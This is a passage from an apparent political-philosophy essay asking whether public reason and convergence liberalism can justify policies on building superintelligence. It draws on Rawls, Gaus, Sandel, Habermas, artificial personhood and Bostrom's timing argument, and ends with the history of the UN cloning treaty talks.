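The case for making B the default starts from those dangers. Exposing people to a serious chance of death without their agreement seems to wrong them, even if nobody dies. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Nobody would think the neighbours had to justify stopping him. On this view, building superintelligence likewise interferes with other people, so anyone who wants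 to build it needs a justification that all of them have reason to accept.

The Truthdig essay weakens its case by adding complaints about low-quality AI videos and citing polls in which Americans say they dislike AI. Disliking a product doesn't give people a right to stop others from using it, as the mosque example shows. The argument from risk doesn't depend on the polls, because it would apply even if all but a few people were enthusiastic about AI.

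Requiring the consent of everyone put at risk would rule out many ordinary activities, including driving. Driving without that consent is perhaps acceptable because most people both create the risk and benefit from the roads, and because any one driver can kill only a few people. With superintelligence, a few companies would create the risk and everyone would bear it. A promise to share the benefits widely would make the two cases more alike, but it would not help anyone who died before receiving them.

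The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that any default can be neutral. In Cato Unbound's *Drawing the Baseline* (2011), he objects that comparing every political order with anarchy arbitrarily privileges anarchy, which many people consider horrible. Some people are equally horrified by a minimal state that doesn't help the poor, and others by a larger state that takes property to help them. Arneson sees no good reason to prefer inaction when people can't all agree to act. He also thinks a political theory should not give extra weight to people who are hard to please, which is what happens when the transhumanist blocks C or the personalist blocks L.

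His objection applies to both defaults. If N is the default, developers can continue while others argue, and if B is the default, sick people wait for a cure that may never come. A supporter of B could reply that failing to cure people is different from exposing them to danger. Most people's moral intuitions support this distinction, but many consequentialists reject it.

Gaus replied to Arneson by suggesting that we look at how people would behave. A justified rule should be an equilibrium, in the sense that each person's own values lead her to keep the rule as long as others do. If she would comply only out of prudence, the rule is below her baseline. Suppose everyone else refrains from building superintelligence, but the transhumanist's values still lead him to train a system in secret. Then he has not really accepted C, even if he says in public that he has. This is a useful test of sincerity,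 but it doesn't show which default is right, and Gaus admitted that it was "not even the beginning of an answer".

The argument from risk seems stronger than the argument from liberty while nobody knows how to control superintelligence, because freedom to research and trade has never included freedom to endanger everyone else's life. But the argument from risk supports something closer to the safety condition in C than to the strict default in B. If someone proved that a system was safe, building it would no longer impose a grave risk, and people who wanted to forbid it would again have to justify doing so.

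The personalist will not accept this. She may think that even a safe superintelligence would harm her by forcing her to live in a world where machines outrank people. Gaus lets her judge rules by her own values, so it may seem arbitrary to stop her from judging harms the same way. But a Catholic in Masley's town may sincerely believe that the mosque will send people to hell. If any harm that someone sincerely believed in could shift the burden of justification, the Muslims would need his permission. So people need a common standard of harm, which would include death and perhaps the loss of self-government but not offence to somebody's doctrine. They would then rely on shared reasons to set the default, even if they relied on private reasons for everything else.

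Lister concludes from disputes like this that eligibility can't be a threshold a law must pass before it has any authority. Reasonable people disagree about how to measure coercion and which laws to judge together, so they will also disagree about which laws are eligible. He prefers to apply the demand for unanimity to reasons, as Rawls does, and to let an ordinary vote decide between policies. Nobody can then block a policy alone, and no default wins automatically. But the personalist and the transhumanist would both have to leave their deepest reasons out of the official argument, which the convergence view was meant to spare them.

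### Whose refusal counts

Neither Rawls nor Gaus thinks every refusal should block a policy. A murderer's dislike of the law against murder, for example, doesn't block it. Rawls requires justification only to citizens who are reasonable in his sense. Gaus requires less agreement on values. His "Members of the Public" are slightly improved versions of actual people, who believe what those people would be justified in believing after a respectable amount of good reasoning from their own commitments. This excludes refusals that come from laziness, spite or misinformation.

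Suppose the transhumanist ranks N above C only because he has heard that a prohibition would shut down the AI systems that hospitals already use. Once someone corrects the error, he may prefer C, and Gaus would count the corrected ranking. If he instead prefers N because he expects engineers to keep control, a respectable amount of reasoning could leave him with the same belief, since experts disagree about it. A theorist could imagine him with complete information, but nobody knows what he would then learn about superintelligence.

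Improving people in this way also raises a moral problem. Wolterstorff thinks it is patronising to coerce someone on the grounds that an improved version of him would agree. The transhumanist may go to prison insisting that he has thought carefully and still rejects the rule. Steven Wall, another critic, asked convergence theorists what they should do when actual citizens deny that everyone has reason to accept a law. If every such denial blocked a law, there might be hardly any laws left. Paul Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, answers that officials should follow the correct account of public justification even if some citizens think a law fails it. This prevents anarchy, but a citizen who disagrees may still feel overruled.

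Someone who welcomes the replacement of humanity is a harder case. Rawls would exclude him if he meant to build our successors without anyone's agreement. But if he wanted to persuade people first, he could be reasonable, and his refusal would then count. If he ranked N first, he would block even a licence, just as the accelerationist does.

Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, put the problem to Gaus with the example of a Grand Inquisitor. The Inquisitor's victims can veto a rule that permits torture, but if persecuting heretics is his deepest commitment, he can apparently veto a rule against it too. Gaus answered with a "Complete Alien", someone who has no reason to accept any of the moral rules others share. The Alien can't veto rules the others make among themselves. They may protect themselves against him, but they can't claim moral authority over him that he has reason to recognise.

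People could protect themselves in this way against someone trying to replace them by force. They wouldn't need his agreement, and it would hardly matter that they had no authority by his standards. But Gaus's answer doesn't allow them to treat everyone with an unusual view of humanity's future as an alien. Most of those people accept rules against murder and fraud and want to live on good terms with their neighbours.

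A theocrat might rank the policies B, C, L, N, just as the Catholic personalist does. He supports a permanent ban because he thinks God commands it, and he would also impose the rest of God's law on everyone. Rawls would exclude him for wanting to use the state in this way, but excluding him changes nothing in this example. With N as the default he has nothing to block, and with B as the default the personalist blocks everything he would. She is reasonable, because she offers others fair terms and does not want to force her religion on them. Excluding people only changes the result if nobody who remains has the same objection.

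Going further and excluding everyone who opposes one's preferred policy would produce agreement only by removing those who disagree. Supporters of a prohibition could exclude the transhumanist as reckless, and he could exclude the personalist as superstitious. The philosopher Joseph Raz suspected there may be no stable position between requiring people's actual agreement and simply requiring that a policy be right. If theorists idealize people only slightly, those people still block nearly every policy, but if theorists idealize them heavily, they agree only because the theorists have given them the right beliefs.

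Arneson would draw the line by the quality of people's reasoning and exclude religious fundamentalists. Gaus wondered whether believing that the Bible is the word of God is odder than a philosopher's trust in natural rights or moral intuitions. He agreed that there has to be a line somewhere, but he didn't think that refusing to respect a religion that practises human sacrifice justifies people in respecting only their own.

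Excluding someone seems defensible if the reason has nothing to do with their view of superintelligence, such as an unwillingness to live with others on fair terms. Ranking N above C is not such a reason. One could ask the transhumanist whether he would let a stranger with different hopes take an equal risk with his life. If he honestly says yes, he is asking for nothing he would refuse others, and it is hard to call him unreasonable. The prohibition's supporters then have to persuade him, change the prohibition, or admit that they are overruling a reasonable person.

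Most theorists also leave foreigners and future generations out of the public, which excludes most of the people whom superintelligence puts at risk. The longtermist can speak for future people, but only as one citizen with her own ranking of policies, and the transhumanist's refusal counts as much as hers.

### Sincerity and assurance

Quong's main objection to the convergence view concerns honesty. Suppose the humanist defends a conditional prohibition to the Catholic personalist by citing his belief that the soul is a gift from God, which she thinks is false. If reasons are considerations that truly support a conclusion, she must think this belief gives him no reason to accept the law, so she can't sincerely say that it justifies the law to him. She can say so only if a reason can be good for one person and not for another. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on public reason explains,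 Quong thinks this is a disputed philosophical claim, and public reason is supposed to avoid relying on such claims.

Convergence theorists can reply that a false belief may be justified. A doctor in 1800 could have had good evidence for a treatment that we now know was useless. If the humanist believes the personalist has reasoned well from what he has learned, she can consider his belief justified but false without holding any unusual theory of reasons. She should also make clear that she doesn't share the belief, as Rawls requires of anyone who reasons from conjecture. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham defends a similar position and argues that political liberals can accept such justifications as legitimate. Quong's objection therefore seems to count more against some ways of arguing for a law than against the idea that people may support it for different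 reasons.

Other critics worry about how judges would interpret the law once it passes. When a law is unclear, judges usually consider its purpose. If the humanist supported C to keep people in control and the Buddhist supported it to protect people from craving, they may disagree about whether an obedient machine that satisfies every desire is "safe". A judge could not use their agreement to decide which of them is right. The drafters could reduce this problem by defining safety in detail, but some of the five might then prefer no rule.

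Even if all five sincerely accept C, each may be afraid to keep to it. Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich discuss this assurance problem in *When Public Reason Fails Us* (2016). A society of people with a sense of justice could act unjustly because nobody was sure the others would act justly. A laboratory that would gladly stop developing superintelligence might continue because it suspected a rival's promise to stop was false.

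Some of Rawls's interpreters, including Paul Weithman and Stephen Macedo, think public reason is meant to solve this problem. In their view, citizens who defend their positions in terms of shared political values show one another that they are committed to fair cooperation. Kogelmann and Stich think public reason can't do this. Vallier and John Thrasher had already pointed out that people can easily talk this way whether or not they are committed. For example, a developer who plans to cheat can still speak of freedom and equality.

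Kogelmann and Stich propose that people argue from one another's doctrines instead. A transhumanist has to work to learn enough Catholic thought to give a Catholic good reasons for a licence, and someone who doesn't intend to cooperate is less likely to make that effort. The more traditions a society has, the more work it takes to address them all, so diversity strengthens this signal of willingness to cooperate. Rawls had treated diversity mainly as a problem to manage. Kogelmann and Stich claim that convergence gives better assurance than consensus, but not that this settles the whole dispute between the two.

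A costly signal works only if the sacrifice it requires is greater than what a cheat would gain by being trusted and smaller than what an honest person would gain. In ordinary politics, a few years of patient listening may meet both conditions. But a company or state that secretly built a superintelligence while its rivals held back might gain more than anyone has ever gained from breaking a promise, and studying theology is a very small sacrifice compared with that.

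A language model can now write a fluent case for licensed development of superintelligence from Thomas Aquinas, the Buddhist scriptures or John Stuart Mill in less than a minute, so a listener can no longer tell from a well-made argument that the speaker took any trouble over it. A developer who wanted to reassure the others would have to give up something it would need in order to cheat, for example by handing over its largest stock of chips or letting rivals' inspectors into its facilities.

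## The objection that superintelligence touches beliefs too deep for agreement

Rawls and the defenders of convergence disagree about which reasons may justify a law, but both think people can accept the same law while disagreeing about the deepest questions. Superintelligence may be an exception. Work by two critics, Jürgen Habermas and the American philosopher Michael Sandel, can be used to argue this, though neither was writing about AI.

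1. People with opposed comprehensive doctrines can agree on a policy only if they leave their deepest disagreements out of it.
2. Anyone who decides whether superintelligence may exist takes a side in some of these disagreements, whether the decision is to build it or to forbid it.
3. Therefore nobody can choose a policy on superintelligence that is neutral between the doctrines.

Defenders of convergence would reject the objection's first step, since they let people support a law for their deepest reasons. But they also let people block a law for those reasons, so rejecting that step does little to answer the objection.

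Rawls never promised that neutral laws would suit every doctrine equally well. When legislators create a national park, a mining company loses and people who worship nature gain. But the legislators can defend the park by citing clean water and recreation, without taking a position on whether wilderness is sacred. The objection succeeds only if superintelligence is different, so that nobody can defend a policy on it without assuming an answer to a deep question.

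### Which deep questions a decision would settle

The beliefs most likely to be too deep for agreement are about whether people can make minds, what humanity's place in the world is, what the future is for, and what a person is.

A legislator can probably ignore the question of whether people can create minds, because superintelligence is defined by what a system can do. An engineer who thinks machines only imitate thought can support the same limit on training runs as a colleague who thinks machines really think, because both expect a superintelligent machine to be able to design the same weapons.

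Beliefs about humanity's place in the world are harder to set aside. People have always been the most capable reasoners on Earth, and many connect this with human dignity or with a duty to look after the rest of creation. A government that allows superintelligence allows this to change, while a permanent ban writes human primacy into law. But allowing the change doesn't deny that people have dignity or duties. Chess programs have beaten the best grandmasters for about twenty years without making anyone's life worth less. A Christian who thinks people matter because they bear God's image can go on thinking so after a machine outperforms them at everything. The decision to build superintelligence contradicts only the belief that humans must always be the most capable reasoners.

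Rawls himself favors one view of what the future is for. He regards political society as a scheme of cooperation that continues indefinitely, and says the idea of one day disbanding it is foreign to that conception. His framework therefore excludes from the outset the view that humanity should make way for better minds. Philosophers do treat that view as open to debate. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether such an extinction would be so bad.

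Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, uses evolutionary evidence to challenge the assumption, common among people who want to build superintelligence, that more intelligence is obviously valuable. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz thinks that even a well-aligned general AI would inherit this weakness. This is a fair point about survival, but most people also value science, music and friendship, and comprehensive doctrines differ on how to weigh such things against long survival.

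The question of what a person is causes the most trouble, and Sandel's case against Rawls begins with an older version of it.

### Sandel on abortion and slavery

In his 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel asks why political values such as toleration and fair cooperation should outweigh moral and religious ones. Rawls doesn't claim that religions are false, and if one of them might be true, something in it might matter more than cooperation.

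In the abortion debate, a liberal may propose that the state take no position on when human life begins and let each woman decide for herself. Sandel replies that whether this is reasonable depends largely on whether the Catholic Church is right about when human life begins. If it is, abortion is morally equivalent to murder, and the liberal has to explain why toleration and women's equality should prevail despite what Sandel counted as 1.5 million deaths a year. Sandel thinks one can defend a right to early abortion, but only by showing that an early foetus differs morally from a child.

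Thomas Nagel described this position in The New York Review of Books, in a review of a later book by Sandel. Its supporters think liberals should say frankly that conservative religious views on abortion are false, since most liberals believe this anyway. Sandel replied to Nagel, as Rose reports in *Abortion and Public Reason*, that liberals who argue this way are no longer setting the moral question aside, because they have answered it.

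Sandel's other example is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, who were competing for a seat in the US Senate. Douglas wanted the people of each western territory to decide whether to allow slavery. He said he did not care whether they voted it up or down, and he feared that a national decision either way could cause a civil war. Lincoln answered that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to it.

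Rawls replied in 1997 that public reason plainly supports Lincoln, because slavery violates the equal basic liberties. Sandel had anticipated this reply. He argued that in 1858 the Constitution accommodated slavery and the Supreme Court had ruled that Black Americans were not citizens, so anyone who took their idea of citizenship from the political culture of the time would have struggled to explain why Lincoln was right. Rawls answers that political values are moral ideas in their own right and do not depend on a country's existing institutions.

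This is a good answer about slavery, but Sandel is still partly right, because no one can apply equal liberty to enslaved people without first accepting that they have a claim to it. Douglas argued that the Declaration of Independence was not meant to include them.

Rawls also gives a general answer to Sandel's question of why political values should come first. He counts a doctrine as reasonable only if its highest values, such as salvation, do not override the political values of a constitutional democracy. A believer may accept this because she thinks God set these limits on her liberty. But this makes the priority of political values true by definition, and someone who thinks that creating a greater mind would be a terrible sin can fairly ask why she should accept the definition.

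Having no special rule for superintelligence resembles Douglas's policy on slavery, because each company or country decides for itself and the government takes no position on whether creating it is wrong. If Sandel is right, this neutrality is reasonable only if creating superintelligence is not gravely wrong. The same argument counts against a permanent ban, which is reasonable only if superintelligence is not a great good that people owe to the sick. Superintelligence also leaves less room for compromise than Sandel's examples. Settlers in Kansas could vote on slavery without binding settlers in Nebraska, but if one country builds superintelligence, every other country has to live with it.

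### Rawls's footnote on abortion

Rawls himself ran into difficulty over abortion when many readers took a footnote in *Political Liberalism* as his attempt to settle the matter. In it, he named three political values that bear on abortion: due respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women as citizens. He wrote that any reasonable balance of these values would give women a qualified right to end a pregnancy in the first three months, and that a doctrine which denied this was to that extent unreasonable.

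Rawls later said he had not meant the footnote as an argument for the right to abortion. It expressed his opinion, he wrote, "but my opinion is not an argument". He added that opponents of abortion could also make a case in public reason, citing Cardinal Joseph Bernardin's appeal to public peace, human rights and commonly accepted moral standards. Rawls did not assess the cardinal's argument. He also pointed out that Catholics who lose the vote need not exercise the right themselves.

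The correction makes public reason fairer, because both sides may now take part, but public reason still isn't neutral about the foetus. "Respect for human life" supports one side or the other only after someone has decided whose life it covers. Rawls could console Catholics who lose a vote on abortion by pointing out that they can refuse to have one. He couldn't say the same to the losers of a vote on superintelligence, because they would have to live in a world that contains a superintelligence.

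### Habermas on the self-understanding of the species

Habermas accepts far more of Rawls's neutrality than Sandel does. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) agrees that philosophers can no longer tell people how to live and that a just society should leave each person to work out her own idea of a good life. But he asks whether philosophers can keep up this restraint when a technology affects how the whole species understands itself.

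His main example is parents who choose their child's genes to improve her. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* points out that such parents may not harm anyone, so Habermas needs a different kind of objection, which he bases on the relationship between the child and her designers. A child who resents her upbringing can argue with her parents and reject what they taught her, but she can't reject her genes in the same way. She may come to see her talents as somebody else's project, and doubt that she is the author of her own life or the equal of the people who designed her. Habermas does not object in the same way to curing a disease, because parents can presume that the child would have consented.

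In the bioethicist Mary Varney Rorty's summary of Habermas, modern states put equal rights before any particular view of the good life, but this morality of equal rights depends on an ethical self-understanding that all moral persons share. If people stopped seeing one another as equal authors of their lives, they might also lose their reason to treat one another fairly. A state that relies on this self-understanding therefore cannot be neutral about whether the self-understanding survives. *Ruptured formalism*, a critical essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, treats this as a sudden change of direction, since Habermas had previously thought that philosophers should not judge the content of people's ethical outlooks.

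The argument applies only partly to superintelligence, because the engineers who build one do not design anybody's children. People who grew up with it might still doubt that their lives were their own if it predicted their choices better than they could and gave advice so good that they never had a reason to refuse it. Habermas's worry applies more closely to the machine itself. Its makers choose its aims before it exists and without its consent, and alignment research is largely about how to do this reliably. If the machine were a person, it would be like a child whose parents had designed her to want what they wanted.

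Habermas also faces a dilemma. A transhumanist may think that humanity has always remade itself and should continue to do so. If all moral persons nevertheless share the self-understanding that Habermas describes, officials can appeal to it as they would to any shared value, and public reason survives. If they do not, it is one more disputed doctrine, and Rawls was right to set accounts of human nature aside.

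Much of what is persuasive in Habermas still works as a public reason. An official could argue that democracy needs citizens who can see themselves as free and equal, and that a technology that destroyed this ability would also destroy democracy. This argument would apply even to a machine that never hurt anyone. But the official would need evidence that superintelligence has this effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it without living alongside one.

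### Machines that might be persons

Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could accept whatever they believed about souls or consciousness. He therefore defined persons by two moral powers. The first, the capacity for a sense of justice, is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and be motivated to act on them. The second, the capacity for a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. Anyone with both powers, and nobody else, counts as an equal citizen when people settle questions of justice.

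In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argue that a machine could have both powers without being sentient, that is, without experiences that feel good or bad. A citizen with a sense of justice has to judge whether a law is fair and act on her judgement, but Rawls does not require her to feel anything in particular. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that today's systems have these powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless engineers design for them, for example by giving a system lasting memory and stable commitments. The system would not have to be superintelligent, since roughly human abilities would be enough.

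The obvious response is to add sentience to the definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that nobody can prove its presence to everyone's satisfaction, even in human beings. If sentience comes in degrees, any threshold will seem arbitrary. A machine might have both moral powers and nearly as much feeling as a human being, yet have no claim on society because it fell just below the threshold. If a person's standing instead rose with her sentience, society would become a caste system in which people with unusually faint feelings ranked below others. The state would also have to inspect the inner lives of candidates for citizenship, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider deeply illiberal.

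This seems convincing as an interpretation of Rawls, but it is less likely to convince the many people who believe that nobody can wrong a thing that feels nothing. If the law followed Rawls's definition, they would have to treat something they saw as an elaborate calculator as a fellow citizen. But requiring sentience would impose a disputed theory on people who think that reason and conscience are what matter. Rawls's definition therefore avoids taking sides only as long as all the candidates for citizenship are human.

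Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses. The first three are to revise the definition by requiring sentience, to reject it in favour of an openly disputed theory of persons, and to extend people's existing rights to machines. The fourth, which they tentatively prefer, is to rethink what people and artificial persons would owe one another. Existing rights would fit machines badly, because a machine might copy itself a thousand times before an election and merge the copies afterwards, and nobody could say how many votes it should have.

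Rawls thought that justice arises among people who are vulnerable, need one another, and are similar enough in ability that no one can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these conditions would hold even for artificial persons of roughly human ability. A superintelligent person would be a much harder case, because it might not need human cooperation at all. If so, Rawls's account would give it no self-interested reason to accept fair terms.

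Others want to stop the question from arising. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published by the Future of Life Institute, states that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". The quoted requirement makes sense only if a machine could deserve personhood. If a developer built one that did anyway, the ban on legal personhood would deny it a status it deserved.

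Pope Leo XIV separates people from machines in another way. As *Artificial Persons* notes, his encyclical describes AI as lacking consciousness and a moral conscience, since it does not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. The abilities that make up a conscience are close to what Rawls calls a sense of justice. If a machine ever had these abilities, Leo could still hold that God made only human beings in his image, but an official could not base a law on that belief without taking Leo's side.

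Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems personhood in advance. Legislators take a side on what a person is whether they pass such a bill or grant personhood, and if they do nothing, machines remain property. The objection therefore succeeds for a machine with both moral powers, because no law on its status would be neutral.

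People could avoid the problem by not building such a machine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think we must respect persons who exist but can choose whether to create them. Klotz adds that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for the conditions in which it can flourish. People who disagree about what a person is might therefore agree to build only systems that clearly lack the moral powers. This agreement would disappoint supporters of succession but would not take away anyone's rights.

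This solution may conflict with safety. If people are to trust a superintelligence when nobody can check its work, it may need to care about fair terms for their own sake, which would make it much more like a person. Developers could instead try to build a machine that obeys its owner and has no conception of the good. Such a machine would raise fewer questions about its rights, but it would give its owner enormous power over everyone else.

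### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Most political defeats are temporary. American women gained a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and lost it in 2022, and both sides are still campaigning. Rawls relies on this when he asks people to accept a vote they think is wrong, because argument in public reason is never "closed once and for all".

Creating a superintelligence might end the argument over whether to create one, in more than one way. If people could not switch it off, they could not act on a change of mind. If they could switch it off but it was a person, they would have to kill it to reverse the decision, and perhaps millions of copies too. So even if engineers proved that they had complete control over the machine, the decision to create it might not be reversible in any acceptable sense.

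One principle in the Declaration is that AI development should not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". People with almost any doctrine have a reason to accept it, because none of them can be sure whose values a permanent arrangement would favour. A permanent ban would also bind later generations. They could repeal it, but people who had died during the ban could not benefit.

Irreversibility therefore strengthens the objection, because people who lose a vote on whether humanity should have a successor may not get another chance.

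### Reasons that everyone shares while the danger is high

Even so, people may not need to answer the deep questions yet. Many experts think that superintelligence could kill everyone, so an official can defend a prohibition by appealing to survival and self-government, without deciding whether Catholics or utilitarians are right about the soul. Someone who thinks the danger is small will dispute her evidence, but he can't object that she is imposing a religion on him.

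Sandel might reply that the official is still assuming that nothing makes the risk worth taking. Someone who thinks humanity exists to create greater minds might accept a 20% chance of extinction. But he would be accepting it for eight billion other people, and the official can refuse to allow that without deciding what humanity exists for. So the objection is too sweeping as a claim about present policy. It would be much stronger if scientists knew that superintelligence was safe, because the official would then lose the reason that lets her avoid the deep questions.

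Quong offers a way to sort the disagreements that would remain. He was responding to a complaint, which Sandel also makes, that people disagree about justice as reasonably as they do about religion, so it is arbitrary to set aside only the religious disagreements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on public reason explains, Quong thinks that religious disagreements are deeper. Two citizens arguing about whether to ban hate speech both value free speech and equality but differ over what these values require. Quong calls this justificatory disagreement. An atheist and a Muslim arguing about God's commands may have no common premise to start from, and their disagreement is foundational. He thinks the state may decide justificatory disputes because even the losers can recognise the values behind the decision.

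The current disputes about danger, jobs and who would own the machine are mostly justificatory. But someone who thinks only God may create a greater mind has little common ground with someone who would welcome that mind as humanity's child. Quong's distinction supports an official who prohibits superintelligence because it is dangerous. If it were safe, the official would have to set aside both views of creation and weigh the cures against the lost jobs and the concentration of power. The believer's main objection would then no longer affect the result. Her opponent's hopes for humanity's child wouldn't count either, but this would hardly comfort her if the official decided that the cures mattered more and someone built the machine.

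Disputes about personhood fit neither category well. Lincoln and Douglas both accepted the words "all men are created equal" but disagreed about whom those words covered. People who argue about artificial persons likewise agree that persons are free and equal, so their disagreement seems justificatory. But if one of them thinks personhood requires feelings or a soul, their shared principle doesn't help them decide whether a being without either is a person.

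### Whether waiting takes a side

Some people defend waiting as the less partisan choice because it keeps options open. A transhumanist and a Catholic can both still hope to get what they want if people delay superintelligence, but one of them may lose for good if people build it now. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence forever. Setting a date reassures the transhumanist that he is not agreeing to a permanent ban, though it would make little sense to keep to 2040 if someone proved superintelligence safe in 2032.

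But a person of eighty may not live until 2040. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

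Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, but would live another 1,400 years on average if superintelligence ended ageing. If building superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing her at once, it gives her an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below about 97%.

That calculation compares building now with never building. Waiting can still be better if it makes superintelligence safer. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so if the risk is 20%, waiting one more year lets more of today's people reach the longer life only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. A year of good safety research might lower it that much at first, but probably not forever. Bostrom's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces, recommends under many assumptions that people move quickly to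 general AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. One reader of Bostrom's paper proposed a different deal, in which 3% of people would live for 1,400 years and the other 97% would die immediately. The average years of life are the same as in a gamble where everyone has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% risk of dying immediately, but hardly anybody would think it right to accept the deal. This suggests that fairness and consent matter as well as years of life.

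In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he left out the aim of reducing existential risk for its own sake. In the comments on the paper, he treats the interests of existing people as one part of a more complex ethics, and agrees with a reader that people also want other things, such as a world they can understand. In his 2003 essay, which counted everyone who might ever live, he concluded that a small reduction in risk could justify even a delay of millions of years. The paper's conclusion is compatible with the essay's because the two address different questions. But anyone deciding how long to wait must also decide whose lives count, and comprehensive doctrines differ on that.

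Waiting is therefore not neutral towards people who would die without cures from superintelligence. An official can't honestly tell them that waiting keeps their options open. While the danger is high, she can still answer that they aren't entitled to save themselves by risking everyone else's life.

If superintelligence were known to be safe, and people could switch it off without wronging anyone, building it would leave most options open, as a ban would. Supporters of a ban could then no longer claim to take no side. If superintelligence could also prevent nearly all deaths, a permanent ban would let up to 60 million people die each year so that others could live in a world without it. Sandel asked liberals to justify abortion rights on the assumption that the Church was right about the foetus, and the ban's supporters would face a similar demand.

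They would have a better answer if AI tools well short of superintelligence could provide most of the same cures. The dying would then lose much less by waiting, and believers could keep a world in which people remained the most capable minds. Researchers don't need to agree on what a person is or what the future is for to find out how many of these cures such tools can provide.

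## What happened when governments sought agreement on cloning and embryo research

Once scientists could clone mammals and keep human embryos alive in a dish, governments had to write rules for people who disagreed about what an embryo is. At the United Nations, they failed to agree on a treaty against human cloning, even though nearly every state wanted to ban the birth of cloned children. A limit on embryo research has been much more successful, although few people ever thought it was exactly right.

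### One clause that nearly everyone accepted

To clone a mammal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell. If this works, the egg develops into an embryo with almost the same genes as the animal that supplied the body cell. Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way. Human reproductive cloning and research cloning both begin with this procedure. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a woman's womb so that she could give birth to a child. In research cloning, which its supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days and destroy it in the process.

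The first agreement took less than a year. In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1998. Article 11 rules out practices contrary to human dignity, "such as the reproductive cloning of human beings". It doesn't define dignity or mention research cloning. As with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, states could accept the norm for their own reasons. The declaration also wasn't binding, so no state had to consider what it would be giving up.

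The *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, credits France and Germany with starting the treaty process. They hoped to ban reproductive cloning quickly, as the one thing everybody agreed to forbid, and to leave research cloning for later. On 12 December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, to consider a convention "against the reproductive cloning of human beings". The UN's official chronology, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, gives the dates and votes that followed.

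States opposed reproductive cloning for different reasons, and on this one clause the UN had something that looked very like an overlapping consensus. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises the speeches at the end of the talks. France wanted an urgent ban on reproductive cloning because of the dangers. Sweden considered it a violation of human dignity. Nigeria thought all cloning violated the sanctity of life, and feared it would expose women in developing countries to exploitation. Singapore's delegate described the opposition to reproductive cloning as unanimous.

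### How the treaty failed over scope

Costa Rica, the United States and their allies insisted that the treaty forbid research cloning too, because they thought nobody should create a human life in order to destroy it for someone else's benefit. In their view, a treaty that left out research cloning would be worse than incomplete, because it would seem to allow scientists to make cloned embryos as long as they never let them live. They also made the practical argument that once laboratories held cloned embryos, only a doctor's decision would separate a legal experiment from an illegal pregnancy, and an inspector was unlikely to be present.

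In November 2002, the Assembly's legal committee had two rival proposals before it and postponed the question for a year. By the following autumn, 45 states were sponsoring a draft resolution for the total ban. Another 14, including Britain, China, Japan, Belgium and Brazil, sponsored a draft that would have banned reproductive cloning but let each state decide about research. France and Germany sponsored neither. UN News' *General Assembly legal committee postpones cloning debate for two years* (2003) points out that both drafts banned all reproductive cloning and differed only over other uses of human cells.

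On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. A United Nations press release records that Belgium and India spoke for the motion and that Uganda and Spain spoke against it. It passed by one vote. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan voted with Britain, China and France. These governments supported the delay for different reasons, some to protect research cloning and others to allow more time to look for a consensus. Nigeria, Uganda and Kazakhstan voted against the motion even though they belonged to the Organization.

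The United States and Costa Rica tried to reverse this in the full Assembly. Aschwanden reports in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* that they apparently found they lacked the votes for a total ban and proposed a shorter delay instead. On 9 December the Assembly agreed to a one-year delay without a vote. In November 2004, again to avoid a divisive vote, the committee gave up on a treaty and took up an Italian proposal for a non-binding declaration. A working group then had three days in February 2005 to finish the text.

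| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone the debate for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Quote UNESCO's article 11 in the preamble | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| 18 February 2005 | Replace the clause on "all forms of human cloning" | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Recommend the declaration to the Assembly | 71 | 35 | 43 |
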